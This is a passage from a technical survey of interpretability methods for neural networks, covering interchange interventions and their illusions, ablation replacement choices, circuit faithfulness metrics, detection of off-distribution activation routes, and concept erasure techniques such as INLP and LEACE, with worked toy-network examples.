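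Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. A swap along a learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of the direction or swapped the entire MLP activation. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP receives the communicated concept as input, so some ignored direction will probably track it, and some other direction can almost always change the MLP's output as intended.

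### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along dimensions that later computation ignores, so a genuine representation of a concept will usually have an ignored part, and finding one is no reason for suspicion.

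Wu and colleagues support this with a toy network from the original paper. For an input x, it has hidden values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third, so it returns x. If the source input is 5 and the target input is 1, a swap along the third value's direction, (0, 0, 1), changes the output from 1 to 5. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they use this part alone, the output rises only to 1.8, a fifth of the full change. The test for illusions would therefore reject the third value's direction, even though both sides accept that the third value carries the signal.

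This counterexample depends on scaling. The remaining part is shorter than the original direction, and they use it at that reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires, the output is 5 and the direction passes the test. The arithmetic doesn't support their claim that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. Even with rescaling, however, the test doesn't work in this network, because the supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too. When there is only one output number, removing the ignored part leaves the same line whatever the original direction was. The test is more informative for GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

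A deeper difficulty is that the same network can be described in other coordinates. In the two-number example, let a = (d + m)/√2 and b = (m − d)/√2. The output is then 5(a + b)/√2. On normal inputs, a and b both track the concept and both affect the output, but their contributions cancel exactly. In these coordinates, the swap changes a real representation of the concept and leaves the opposing one in place. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, so the algebra gives no reason to prefer either.

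Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and give reasons to prefer the first description for GPT-2. They think it unlikely that strong features often cancel almost perfectly, especially in every MLP between two communicating components, and the result with random weights suggests that such pairs exist whatever the MLP has learned. They also treat components such as attention heads and MLPs as meaningful units, because these seem to have different functions. This is a plausible assumption about what makes a good explanation, but the swaps cannot test it.

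The two groups also disagree about the strength of the evidence. Wu and colleagues regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and note that the preference score can change a lot without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components with this effect would change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that, in the experiment on facts, each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it might only mean "return the source's answer". This objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used different names, objects and sentence templates for testing than for training.

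When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on names, they reached about 70% interchange accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both groups accept the measurements and conclude that GPT-2 does not rely on this MLP for name position. They disagree about how to describe a direction that can still produce part of the effect. This disagreement matters more in models where nobody has traced the circuit.

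### How much of the success belongs to the method?

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) tested whether DAS works partly because it can make a model do almost anything. Their benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks built from pairs of sentences that differ in one feature. For example, a model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" but "The authors near the senators" with "are". They swapped activations along one direction between the two sentences and measured the change in the log odds of the two continuations, where 0 means no effect. They compared seven ways of choosing the direction, training on 400 examples per task and testing on 100 others.

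In the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, DAS scored 9.95, against 3.42 for a linear probe, 2.91 for a difference of averages and 0.01 for a random vector. Arora and colleagues then adapted the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang by training the methods to produce arbitrary outputs with no linguistic basis. After adjusting for how well each method did this, DAS scored 2.48, the probe 3.79 and the difference of averages 2.85. The probe's adjusted scores were higher than those of DAS in all six models with at least 160 million parameters. A good part of DAS's original lead therefore came from its ability to impose a mapping on the model, though this doesn't show that the directions it found were illusory.

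The problem becomes extreme if the method is not limited to directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *alignment map* for an invertible function that converts activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variables of an algorithm. DAS uses a rotation, but the theory behind it also allows nonlinear maps. The paper proves that if any alignment map is allowed, every network that solves a task can be aligned with every algorithm that solves it, under a few further assumptions. The main ones are that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input exactly, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it.

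Roughly, an unlimited map can use the activation to identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the network give this answer. A perfect score then provides no evidence of how the network normally reaches its answers.

The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the same kind of sentences about two people. A nonlinear map reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the trained model. In experiments on a small network, however, one proposed algorithm stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps. The researchers attribute this to the maps' limited capacity.

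A map trained on one set of names was much less accurate when tested on another, probably because it had memorized how to handle particular names. Limiting the search to linear maps is therefore a sensible precaution, but it assumes that the network represents concepts linearly. It also doesn't rule out the illusion in GPT-2, which involved a single direction and persisted when the names changed.

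### Function vectors that steer but cannot be read

If steering works even though the answer cannot be read from the model, it might be acting through a route the model does not normally use. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for such cases using *function vectors*. To make each vector, he averaged the model's activations over 15 prompts that contained examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals, and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples. He then steered with the vector on prompts without examples and recorded the best accuracy across layers and steering strengths.

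He tested 12 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, translation into Spanish and naming a word's first letter, on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. In his terminology, a task is steerable if the vector gives more than 10% accuracy. It is "decodable" if the logit lens ranks the correct token among its top ten in more than 10% of cases at some layer, in a run without steering. This is narrower than recovery by any probe. (One task, reversing the sentiment of a text, needed a different readout.)

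Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both steerable and decodable, 10 were only steerable, 3 were only decodable, and 1 was neither. On the capitals task in the base version of Llama, steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy, though a table of averages over prompt templates gives 66.5%. The logit lens never exceeded 5.6% accuracy.

Better readouts recovered some of the missing answers. A simple tuned lens recovered only 1 of 14 (the paper reports 14 cases for this analysis, not 10), and a probe with a hidden layer recovered 5 of the 10. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the lens scored 8.1% and the probe 91.2%, while a control probe trained on shuffled labels scored 34.6%.

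Nadaf considers the remaining five cases the strongest evidence that steering can work without decodability. But three of them concern the colors of objects, where the control probe did as well as the real one because a few common colors cover most of the answers. The probe is therefore uninformative for those three, and the claim rests on the other two.

The finding also doesn't show that the vectors work through an abnormal route. The lens tests for a particular answer, such as "Paris", whereas the vector comes from examples with many different answers and may represent only the task of naming a capital. Later layers could then carry out the task normally. Consistent with this, applying the logit lens to the vectors themselves produced almost no correct answers, even when the vectors steered well. This may also explain why Nadaf's vectors worked best in early layers, while Billa, whose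 vectors pushed toward one particular answer, could steer only in layers where the logit lens worked.

### Controls

One useful control is to repeat the edit with random directions. If they change the output as much as the chosen direction does, the model is probably just sensitive to disturbance. The edits must be the same size, which a swap doesn't guarantee. A swap moves the activation only as far as the two activations differ along the direction, and this distance is usually small for a random direction. The random vectors in CausalGym may therefore have scored near zero partly because they hardly moved the activation. A fairer comparison would add a random vector as long as the actual edit. Even this would not expose the illusion in GPT-2, because the learned direction there does work better than most others.

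Held-out prompts test whether an edit has been fitted to particular examples. They should contain new names, facts and sentence forms, because a random split of very similar prompts is too easy a test. Held-out prompts exposed the nonlinear maps that had memorized names, but the direction in GPT-2's MLP still worked on them. A dormant route can work on new prompts as long as the disconnected part tracks the concept in those prompts.

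To detect a dormant route, researchers have to check whether the part of the direction that affects later layers varies with the concept on normal inputs. In the two-number example, recording m on normal inputs is enough, because m is always 0 there. In GPT-2's MLP, the part that could affect the output distinguished the two name orders much less well than the part that could not. Swapping the component's entire activation is a useful second check because it copies a state that the model really produces.

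The check is harder in the residual stream, where many later components use the same vector. Makelov and colleagues found no direction after layer 8 that leaves all of them unaffected, so they had to rely on what was already known about three of the name-copying heads. They still recommend searching there, because everything computed earlier at a token has to pass through its residual stream, so no normal route at that token can bypass the edit. This helps with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which is also in the residual stream, but the clamp set it far beyond its observed range, where its natural variation is weak evidence of how later layers will respond.

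## Ablation: zero, mean and resampled replacements, and activations the model never produces

Ablation, like strong clamping, can put a network into a state it never normally produces. Later layers always receive some value from a component, so a researcher can remove the component's information only by replacing that value with another. Some of the usual replacements are values the component never takes. If performance then drops, the cause may be the strange value rather than the missing information.

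### Choosing a replacement

Let A(x) be the activation of a component on input x, where the component can be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a feature. Ablation means running the network on x with another value in place of A(x). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) reviews the common methods and adds a new one, optimal ablation. In the table below, x′ is a random input from the same dataset, and π(x) is a copy of x with only the relevant detail changed, such as the names in a sentence about two people.

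| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the component contributes | Nothing |
| Mean | Average of A(x′) over the dataset | Whatever varies across the dataset | Whatever is the same on every input |
| Resample | A(x′) for one random x′ | Everything specific to x | Whatever is the same on every input, along with false information from x′ |
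| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | The detail that differs in π(x) | Everything else about x |
| Counterfactual mean | Average of A(π(x′)) over the dataset | Whatever varies across the altered inputs | Whatever the altered inputs share |
| Noise | A(x) + random noise | Differences that are small compared with the noise | A blurred version of A(x) |
| Optimal | The constant a* that does the least damage | Everything specific to x | Nothing about x, though a* may suit a typical input |

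Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement does not depend on x, as with zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation. Counterfactual and noise ablation are *partial*, because the replacement still carries information about x. A partial ablation is often better for testing whether a network uses a particular concept. If a total ablation of an attention head ruins the output, we learn only that something the head computes matters, whereas if changing just the names in the head's input ruins the output, we learn that the names matter.

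Optimal ablation uses the constant

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the network's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart they are. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No total ablation has a lower average loss than fixing the component at a*, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and cannot do better on average than the best constant.

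Replacing an activation can do harm in two ways. It removes information about the input x, which Li and Janson call *deletion*. It also adds new information, which may lead later layers to process x as if it were a different input, or in a way they never processed any input during training. Li and Janson call this second effect *spoofing*. They look for the least damaging constant because they want to measure deletion alone.

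### A component that outputs only 9 or 11

Suppose a component outputs a = 9 on half of all inputs and a = 11 on the other half. Two later units receive this number:

low = ReLU(8 − a)

middle = ReLU(1 − |a − 10|)

ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. (A real network would need an extra layer to compute the absolute value.) Both units output 0 whether a is 9 or 11, so they output 0 on all normal inputs.

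If the network's output is low + middle, it is always 0, whether a is 9 or 11. Zero ablation changes the output to 8 because it makes the low unit fire. Mean ablation sets a to 10, which makes the middle unit fire and changes the output to 1. Either result would wrongly suggest that the network needs the component's information. Resampling gives 9 or 11, so both units stay silent and the output correctly stays at 0. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 would also mislead, because when a is 9, one of the two units fires in about 64% of runs.

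Now suppose the output is (a − 10) + low + middle, which is normally −1 or 1. Here the network does use the component. The table compares each ablation with the normal output.

| Ablation | Value of a | Output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 5 |
| Mean | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Resample | 9 or 11 | −1 or 1 | 2 |
| Optimal | 9.5 | 0 | 1 |

If the activation is replaced with any constant, the network cannot distinguish the two kinds of input, and the error is at least 1. On Li and Janson's account, any error above 1 is due to spoofing, which makes up four-fifths of the error from zero ablation. Resampling keeps both units inactive, but it passes on the wrong number half the time.

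The component never takes the optimal constant, 9.5, either. This constant works because the middle unit fires at 0.5 and exactly cancels the −0.5 from the rest of the formula. Optimal ablation therefore finds the least damaging constant but does not guarantee a normal state, and it may limit the damage by activating a unit that is inactive on every normal input. Li and Janson expect a* to be the value most consistent with the rest of the network, which may usually be true, but the definition does not require it.

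Resampling is safe in this example only because a single component changes. Suppose another component, b, always has the same value as a. Resampling a alone produces the pairs (9, 11) and (11, 9) half the time, and neither occurs on normal inputs. A unit that computes ReLU(|a − b| − 1) outputs 0 on normal inputs and 1 on these pairs. Resampling a and b together, from the same input, avoids the problem.

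Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that combining coordinates from different normal activations can almost always produce an abnormal one. Suppose that normal activations have two coordinates, measured from the center of a disc of radius r that they fill. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both normal, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is √2 r from the center and so outside the disc. The general proof covers every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates, where all combinations are normal. A researcher who swaps coordinates often enough will therefore produce abnormal activations, although the proof does not show how common they are or whether they affect the output.

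### When zero means "off"

Zero is a natural replacement value for a sparse feature because the feature is zero on most tokens, so later layers have often processed activations without it. But setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to zero while the features that normally accompany it all stay active may put the network in a state it rarely or never reaches by itself.

An attention head has no "off" value. Setting its output to zero also removes the constant contribution it makes to the residual stream on every input, which later layers may depend on. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that zero ablation is equivalent to deleting the component, and mean ablation to replacing it with a fixed vector.

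The same is true of many individual neurons. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama plotted the activations of neurons in the attention layers of the language model RoBERTa. Most neurons had a roughly symmetric distribution around zero, but a minority did not. One had two peaks, neither at zero, much like the component that outputs 9 or 11. For such neurons, they propose *peak ablation*, which replaces an activation with the neuron's most common value instead of its average.

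Neurons that end in a ReLU are closer to sparse features, because they output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit is usually at zero and occasionally very active, its mean may be a value it seldom takes. This may explain why *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that fixing a unit at its mean hurt the performance of image classifiers more than fixing it at zero.

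Morcos and colleagues therefore replaced activations with zero in all their ablations. They found that a unit's selectivity for one class of images poorly predicted its importance. The correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was only 0.095 in a small network trained on handwritten digits, and −0.428 in networks trained on small photographs.

### How much the choice matters in language models

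Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small one at a time on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. If optimal ablation fairly measures the effect of deleting a component, spoofing caused almost nine-tenths of the typical effect of zeroing one. Optimal ablation also ranked the components more like counterfactual ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

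They also compared optimal ablation with noise in *causal tracing*, a method for locating the components that retrieve a fact. The researcher corrupts the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restores the normal activations of a few layers and measures how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. The original method corrupts the subject by adding noise to its word vectors, with a standard deviation three times that of normal word vectors. With noise in GPT-2 XL, restoring five neighboring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability. With an optimal constant in place of the subject, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%.

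The method itself produces some of this increase, because Li and Janson chose the constant separately for each set of layers to make restoring those layers work as well as possible. But that cannot explain why recovery fell for apparently unimportant layers, from an average of 7.0% with noise to 1.7% for windows centered on layers 15 to 23.

García-Carrasco and colleagues compared zero and mean ablation by pruning GPT-2 Small for single tasks. Starting from the last layer, they ablated each component in turn and removed it permanently if the model's predictions changed little enough. When the task was to predict the last letter of an acronym ("The Chief Executive Officer (CE"), they could remove at most about 20% of the model with zero ablation before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy on their validation data. They attribute the difference to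 zero ablation giving later components off-distribution inputs.

This explanation is plausible, but their pruned model may also do so well partly because the fixed vectors already do some of the task. They computed the means on prompts for the same task, so each mean keeps whatever those prompts have in common, possibly including the information that the next token should be a capital letter. Zero ablation removes this shared information as well.

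Pochinkov and colleagues set randomly chosen attention neurons to fixed values while models processed ordinary text and images, and found that no replacement method was best throughout. With half of the attention neurons ablated in Mistral 7B, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. Accuracy fell further, to between 17.9% and 27.0%, with activations from random or generated text. In a vision model, peak, mean and zero ablation did not differ significantly. In RoBERTa, activations from random tokens sometimes did best when almost all the neurons were ablated.

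Resampling may do poorly here even though every replacement is a value that the neuron has produced. Replacing a number of variance V with its mean causes an average squared change of V, while replacing it with an independent sample from the same distribution causes an average squared change of 2V. The random inputs also differ from ordinary text, and the resampled values are combined with those of other neurons still responding to the real input, so the overall activation can be unrealistic even when each value is realistic.

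Zero ablation remains common. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used it to test attention heads in two models trained to reason step by step. Zeroing a small group of heads that they had identified with trivia questions reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores to 0 on all four benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science. In a 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the corresponding group raised two scores and lowered two slightly. The smaller model evidently cannot run normally with those heads at zero, but the zeros alone could have disrupted everything downstream, so the result does not establish that the heads carry information needed for reasoning. Repeating the test with mean or resampled activations would help to separate these explanations.

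### What a circuit score measures

The choice of replacement also affects scores for *circuits*, the sets of components that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behavior. A common test ablates everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behavior survives. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders applied variations of this test to a published circuit for GPT-2 Small's sentences about two people. The score is

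100 × (preference for the correct name with the ablation) / (preference in the full model)

where the preference is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names. The circuit's discoverers had measured 87%, using mean ablation on whole components and separating the positions in the sentence.

Miller and colleagues got lower scores when they resampled instead of using means, and when they stopped treating positions separately. They got much higher scores when they ablated connections between components rather than whole components. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which treated connections and positions separately, had a median score well above 100%, meaning the reduced network preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

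Averaging each prompt's percentage gave higher scores than dividing one average by the other. Results for individual prompts also varied widely, so a circuit can match the full model on average while failing to match it on many prompts.

Some of these differences arise because the methods remove different information, not because of measurement error. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer, whose weights came from a known program, that reports at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection seem essential. Earlier researchers had tested three circuit-finding algorithms that use resampling, but the correct answer they compared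 them with assumed zero ablation, and all three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the answer that fits resampling, all three scored perfectly.

They conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Zero ablation suits a circuit that should include the decision to output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one that only has to pick the right name. The same applies to single concepts. If every prompt in a dataset contains a concept, neither mean ablation nor resampling within that dataset can show whether the network uses it.

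Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is the best standard for circuits. With 1,000 connections, the best circuits they found had 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, and 88% lower loss than under resampling. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the manually identified one had only 29% lower loss than the manual circuit, while under the other methods even smaller circuits had 84–85% lower loss than it. Li and Janson take this smaller gap as support for their method, because the manual circuit probably contains the important components.

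The result is encouraging, but it may also show how much the constants can help. They contain no information about a particular input, but gradient descent fits them together with the circuit, and they may make the remaining components do the task better than they would in the full network. In the 9-or-11 example, 9.5 is such a constant.

### Causal scrubbing and activation patching

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, uses resampling to test a complete hypothesis about a network. The hypothesis specifies which differences between inputs should not matter to each part of the network. The researcher replaces each part's activation with one from an input that differs only in those respects. If the hypothesis is right, the network's behavior should stay the same when all these replacements are made together. For the network with output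 low + middle, the hypothesis that the difference between 9 and 11 is irrelevant would pass, whereas zero or mean ablation would wrongly count against it.

According to Miller and colleagues, a key part of causal scrubbing is to treat every path from input to output separately, so one component can receive different replacements on different paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full test impractical.

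Later papers differ on whether causal scrubbing keeps the network in a normal state. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes its resampling as a way to keep tests on-distribution, while Grant and colleagues list it among methods that deliberately create abnormal representations. Both are partly right, because the network has produced each replacement activation but may never have produced them in that combination.

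*Activation patching* is a general name for replacing activations with values from another run. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared versions of it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Miller and colleagues cite them for the warning that both zeros and noise can take a model far off-distribution. Li and Janson cite them, among others, for recommending counterfactual inputs, which share most of their tokens with the original and so reduce the risk of contradictory information. This helps only if a suitable counterfactual exists. A name or a year is easy to change, but for a broader behavior, such as writing politely, it may be unclear which single detail to change.

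Researchers can patch altered activations into a run on the normal input, or restore normal activations in a run on the altered input. When applied to a circuit's components, the first method tests whether they are necessary and the second tests whether they are sufficient. Miller and colleagues note that restoring whole components also lets the normal signal travel through connections outside the proposed circuit, so a successful result may overstate what the circuit can do alone.

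### When an abnormal state matters

Off-distribution activations are a problem for other interventions too. Grant and colleagues examined edits along a difference of averages, SAE reconstructions, and swaps with a variant of DAS. They measured the *Earth Mover's Distance* between edited and normal activations, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. For all three, it was larger than the distance between two samples of normal activations.

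A large distance is harmless if the edit moves the activation only along causally disconnected directions. Other abnormal values can be harmless too. In the 9-or-11 example, a = 15 never occurs, but the low and middle units stay inactive at that value.

Grant and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a network of three units that receive four numbers:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

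u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the three outputs add up to more than 0. Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which make u₁ or u₂ fire. Inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which make none of the units fire. Unit u₃ does not fire for any of these four activations.

The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the B activations gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5). The network outputs "A" both times, so an experimenter would count two successes. But on (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) only u₃ fires, so this output comes from a unit that no normal input activates. On (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) only u₁ fires, as it does for some class A inputs.

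Grant and colleagues suggest projecting an edited activation back to the nearest point between normal activations of the intended class. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, where no unit fires and the answer is no longer "A". They take this as confirmation that the edit had worked through the abnormal route. However, the same projection also cancels the edit that worked through u₁. This kind of projection can reject edits that use the ordinary route because an average of normal activations may not be a normal activation, which is also why mean ablation fails in the 9-or-11 example.

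An abnormal activation may also go unnoticed until something else changes. In an extended version of this network, Grant and colleagues add a number from the context that can push the answer to a third class, C. Normally it has no such effect below 1, but after the edit that activates u₃, any value above 0.75 is enough. Someone who tested the edit only with smaller values would have judged it safe. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in several contexts.

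An abnormal state may not be a problem when the claim is that a direction is sufficient to control a model, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. If the claim is about how the model normally produces an answer, the state is a problem when it makes later layers reach that answer by a different route than usual.

### Detecting answers that come by an abnormal route

Liu and Chen tested whether researchers can detect this. They added hidden units to four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Like the low unit in the 9-or-11 example, these units fire only when their input passes a threshold that no benchmark prompt reaches, so the models' normal decisions stayed the same. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". If an intervention produced the intended answer, Liu and Chen could switch off the hidden units and see whether the answer changed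 back.

The obvious warning sign is the distance between the edited activation and the nearest normal one. Liu and Chen evaluate such a score by the probability that it rates a success through the hidden units as more suspicious than a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. The distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and no higher than 0.62 on the other. Successes through the hidden units were often closer to normal activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can trigger a hidden unit, while changing the answer by the normal route often takes a larger one.

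A test of later layers did better. It recorded the range of each later MLP neuron on normal inputs with the same answer, repeated the intervention with every neuron held within its range, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when a hidden route relied on neurons outside their normal ranges.

They also built a harder case, in which the hidden route works through 128 existing neurons that each stay within their normal range but form an abnormal combination. In the three larger models, the score then fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. Moving the later activations toward nearby normal ones before applying the ranges raised it to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these settings, but for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.48. Resampling one of two linked components causes the same difficulty, because each value can be normal while the combination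 is not.

In models without added units, at most 0.8% of successful ordinary interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges, for any method, task and model. The main exception came when Liu and Chen ran DAS on Qwen2.5-7B but barred it from the direction it would normally choose and from the activations' main direction of variation. On the "is" or "are" task, 49 of 154 successes failed the test. These are only suspected cases, since nobody knows the model's real mechanism and later layers may compensate for the restriction (self-repair).

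The low rate is some evidence against hidden routes that involve unusual values in single neurons. It is only weak evidence against routes that involve unusual combinations of values, because the same test detected at most 2.6% of the successes that used such combinations in the models with added units. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a route through attention.

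### Keeping edits close to normal activations

One remedy is to train the intervention to produce more normal activations. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS for the distance between the edited activation and an average of normal activations with the intended variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the Earth Mover's Distance without reducing the accuracy of the swaps. In a synthetic task, using the penalty in place of the usual training on answers cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes left out of training.

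Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that an edit avoids hidden routes, and Liu and Chen's results support this caution. Liu and Chen instead penalize abnormal activations in later layers. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, when the added units used out-of-range neurons, at least 98.5% of DAS's successes without the penalty came mainly from those units. With the penalty, that share fell below 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

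The penalty was much less effective when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. It made successes rarer, but 92–100% of the remaining ones still depended mainly on the added units. They advise against trusting successes from such restricted searches, even with the penalty.

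## Removing a concept completely: erasure, redundancy and self-repair

An ablation can also leave the output unchanged although the network uses the concept. Suppose that two units each record whether a concept is present, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and that the network computes

output = min(h1 + h2, 1)

When the concept is present, h1 = h2 = 1 and the output is 1. Setting either unit to 0 leaves the output at min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, but setting both to 0 gives an output of 0. Either unit is enough to produce the output, so neither is necessary. Someone who ablates one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

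The spare copy may also appear only after the ablation, which is called *self-repair*. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy model in which one component passes on its input, x = u, and a later component adds f to it, where f is 0 if x equals u, and u otherwise. Setting x to 0 therefore leaves the output at u. An experimenter can expose self-repair by holding the later component at its normal value during the ablation. That doesn't help with min(h1 + h2, 1), where the experimenter has to remove both copies together.

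*Concept erasure* tries to remove every copy of a concept from an activation at once. It edits the activation so that no probe of a given type can predict the concept from it.

### From one direction to a guarantee

The simplest edit takes the direction w of a linear probe, scaled to length 1, and subtracts the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (w · h) w

Now w · h′ is 0 for every input, so this probe can no longer tell inputs apart. A new probe may still predict the concept, for instance if the first relied on one noisy copy of it and another remains. Iterative null-space projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore repeats the step. It fits a new linear probe to the edited activations, removes that probe's directions, and stops when a new probe is hardly more accurate than always guessing the most common label. A probe for 12 labels has 12 directions,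 so the number removed grows quickly.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced this loop with a formula. They proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. The standard loss functions for probes are convex, so a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class's average activation. If all the classes have the same average, always guessing the probe's output at that average does at least as well as the probe.

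LEACE makes these averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations, among edits that only multiply by a matrix and add a constant. For a concept with two values, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, the edit is

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here μ is the overall average activation and δ is the difference between the two classes' averages. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction.

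In the min(h1 + h2, 1) network, if the concept is present half the time, LEACE sets both units to 0.5 on every input, so the output is always 1. An experimenter who tests only inputs with the concept would still see no change. The output changes only on inputs without the concept, where it rises from 0 to 1.

Despite this guarantee, erasing a concept can change the output of a network that never used it. In the earlier two-unit network, x1 and x2 agree 90% of the time and the output is h1, so the network doesn't use x2. Erasing x2 with LEACE sets h2 to 0.5 and changes h1 to h1 − 0.8(h2 − 0.5), using the original h2, which moves the output by 0.4 on every input. The edit has to change h1 because otherwise a probe could still read x2 from it with 90% accuracy.

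Even so, a nonlinear classifier could identify x2 every time, because the edited h1 is 0.6 or −0.4 when x2 = 1 and 0.4 or 1.4 when x2 = 0. A hand-picked threshold at 0.5 would be right 90% of the time, even though a linear probe fitted in the usual way would learn nothing. The theorem limits the average loss of a linear score, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that such a score can still rank inputs informatively when the class averages are equal.

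### Nonlinear readers

A network's layers are nonlinear, so a concept that linear probes can't find may still affect them. Belrose and colleagues suggest that linear erasure may be enough in practice, because networks seem to store many features along directions. They also conjecture that erasing a concept so that no nonlinear function can recover it, without damaging other information, requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

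Several 2026 papers try to get closer to that goal. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) gradually removes nonlinear dependence between activations and a concept, and tracks how much other information is lost. It reports that the loss is smaller for more capable models, whose representations separate concepts better.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to turn an activation x into a code z, and a decoder to rebuild x from z and the concept's value c. The loss penalizes poor reconstruction and any statistical dependence between z and c. Since the decoder receives c separately, z doesn't need to contain it. If reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of c, then no method can recover c from z, and z keeps all the other information in x. The proof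 assumes that this other information is independent of the concept, and it doesn't show that training achieves perfect reconstruction or makes z independent of c.

They tested the method on BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. After they applied it to activations from short biographies, new classifiers could identify gender only about 56% of the time, roughly chance, but could still identify the person's profession 74% of the time. At the same gender accuracy, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 56%, or 61% when Obliviator had access to the profession labels.

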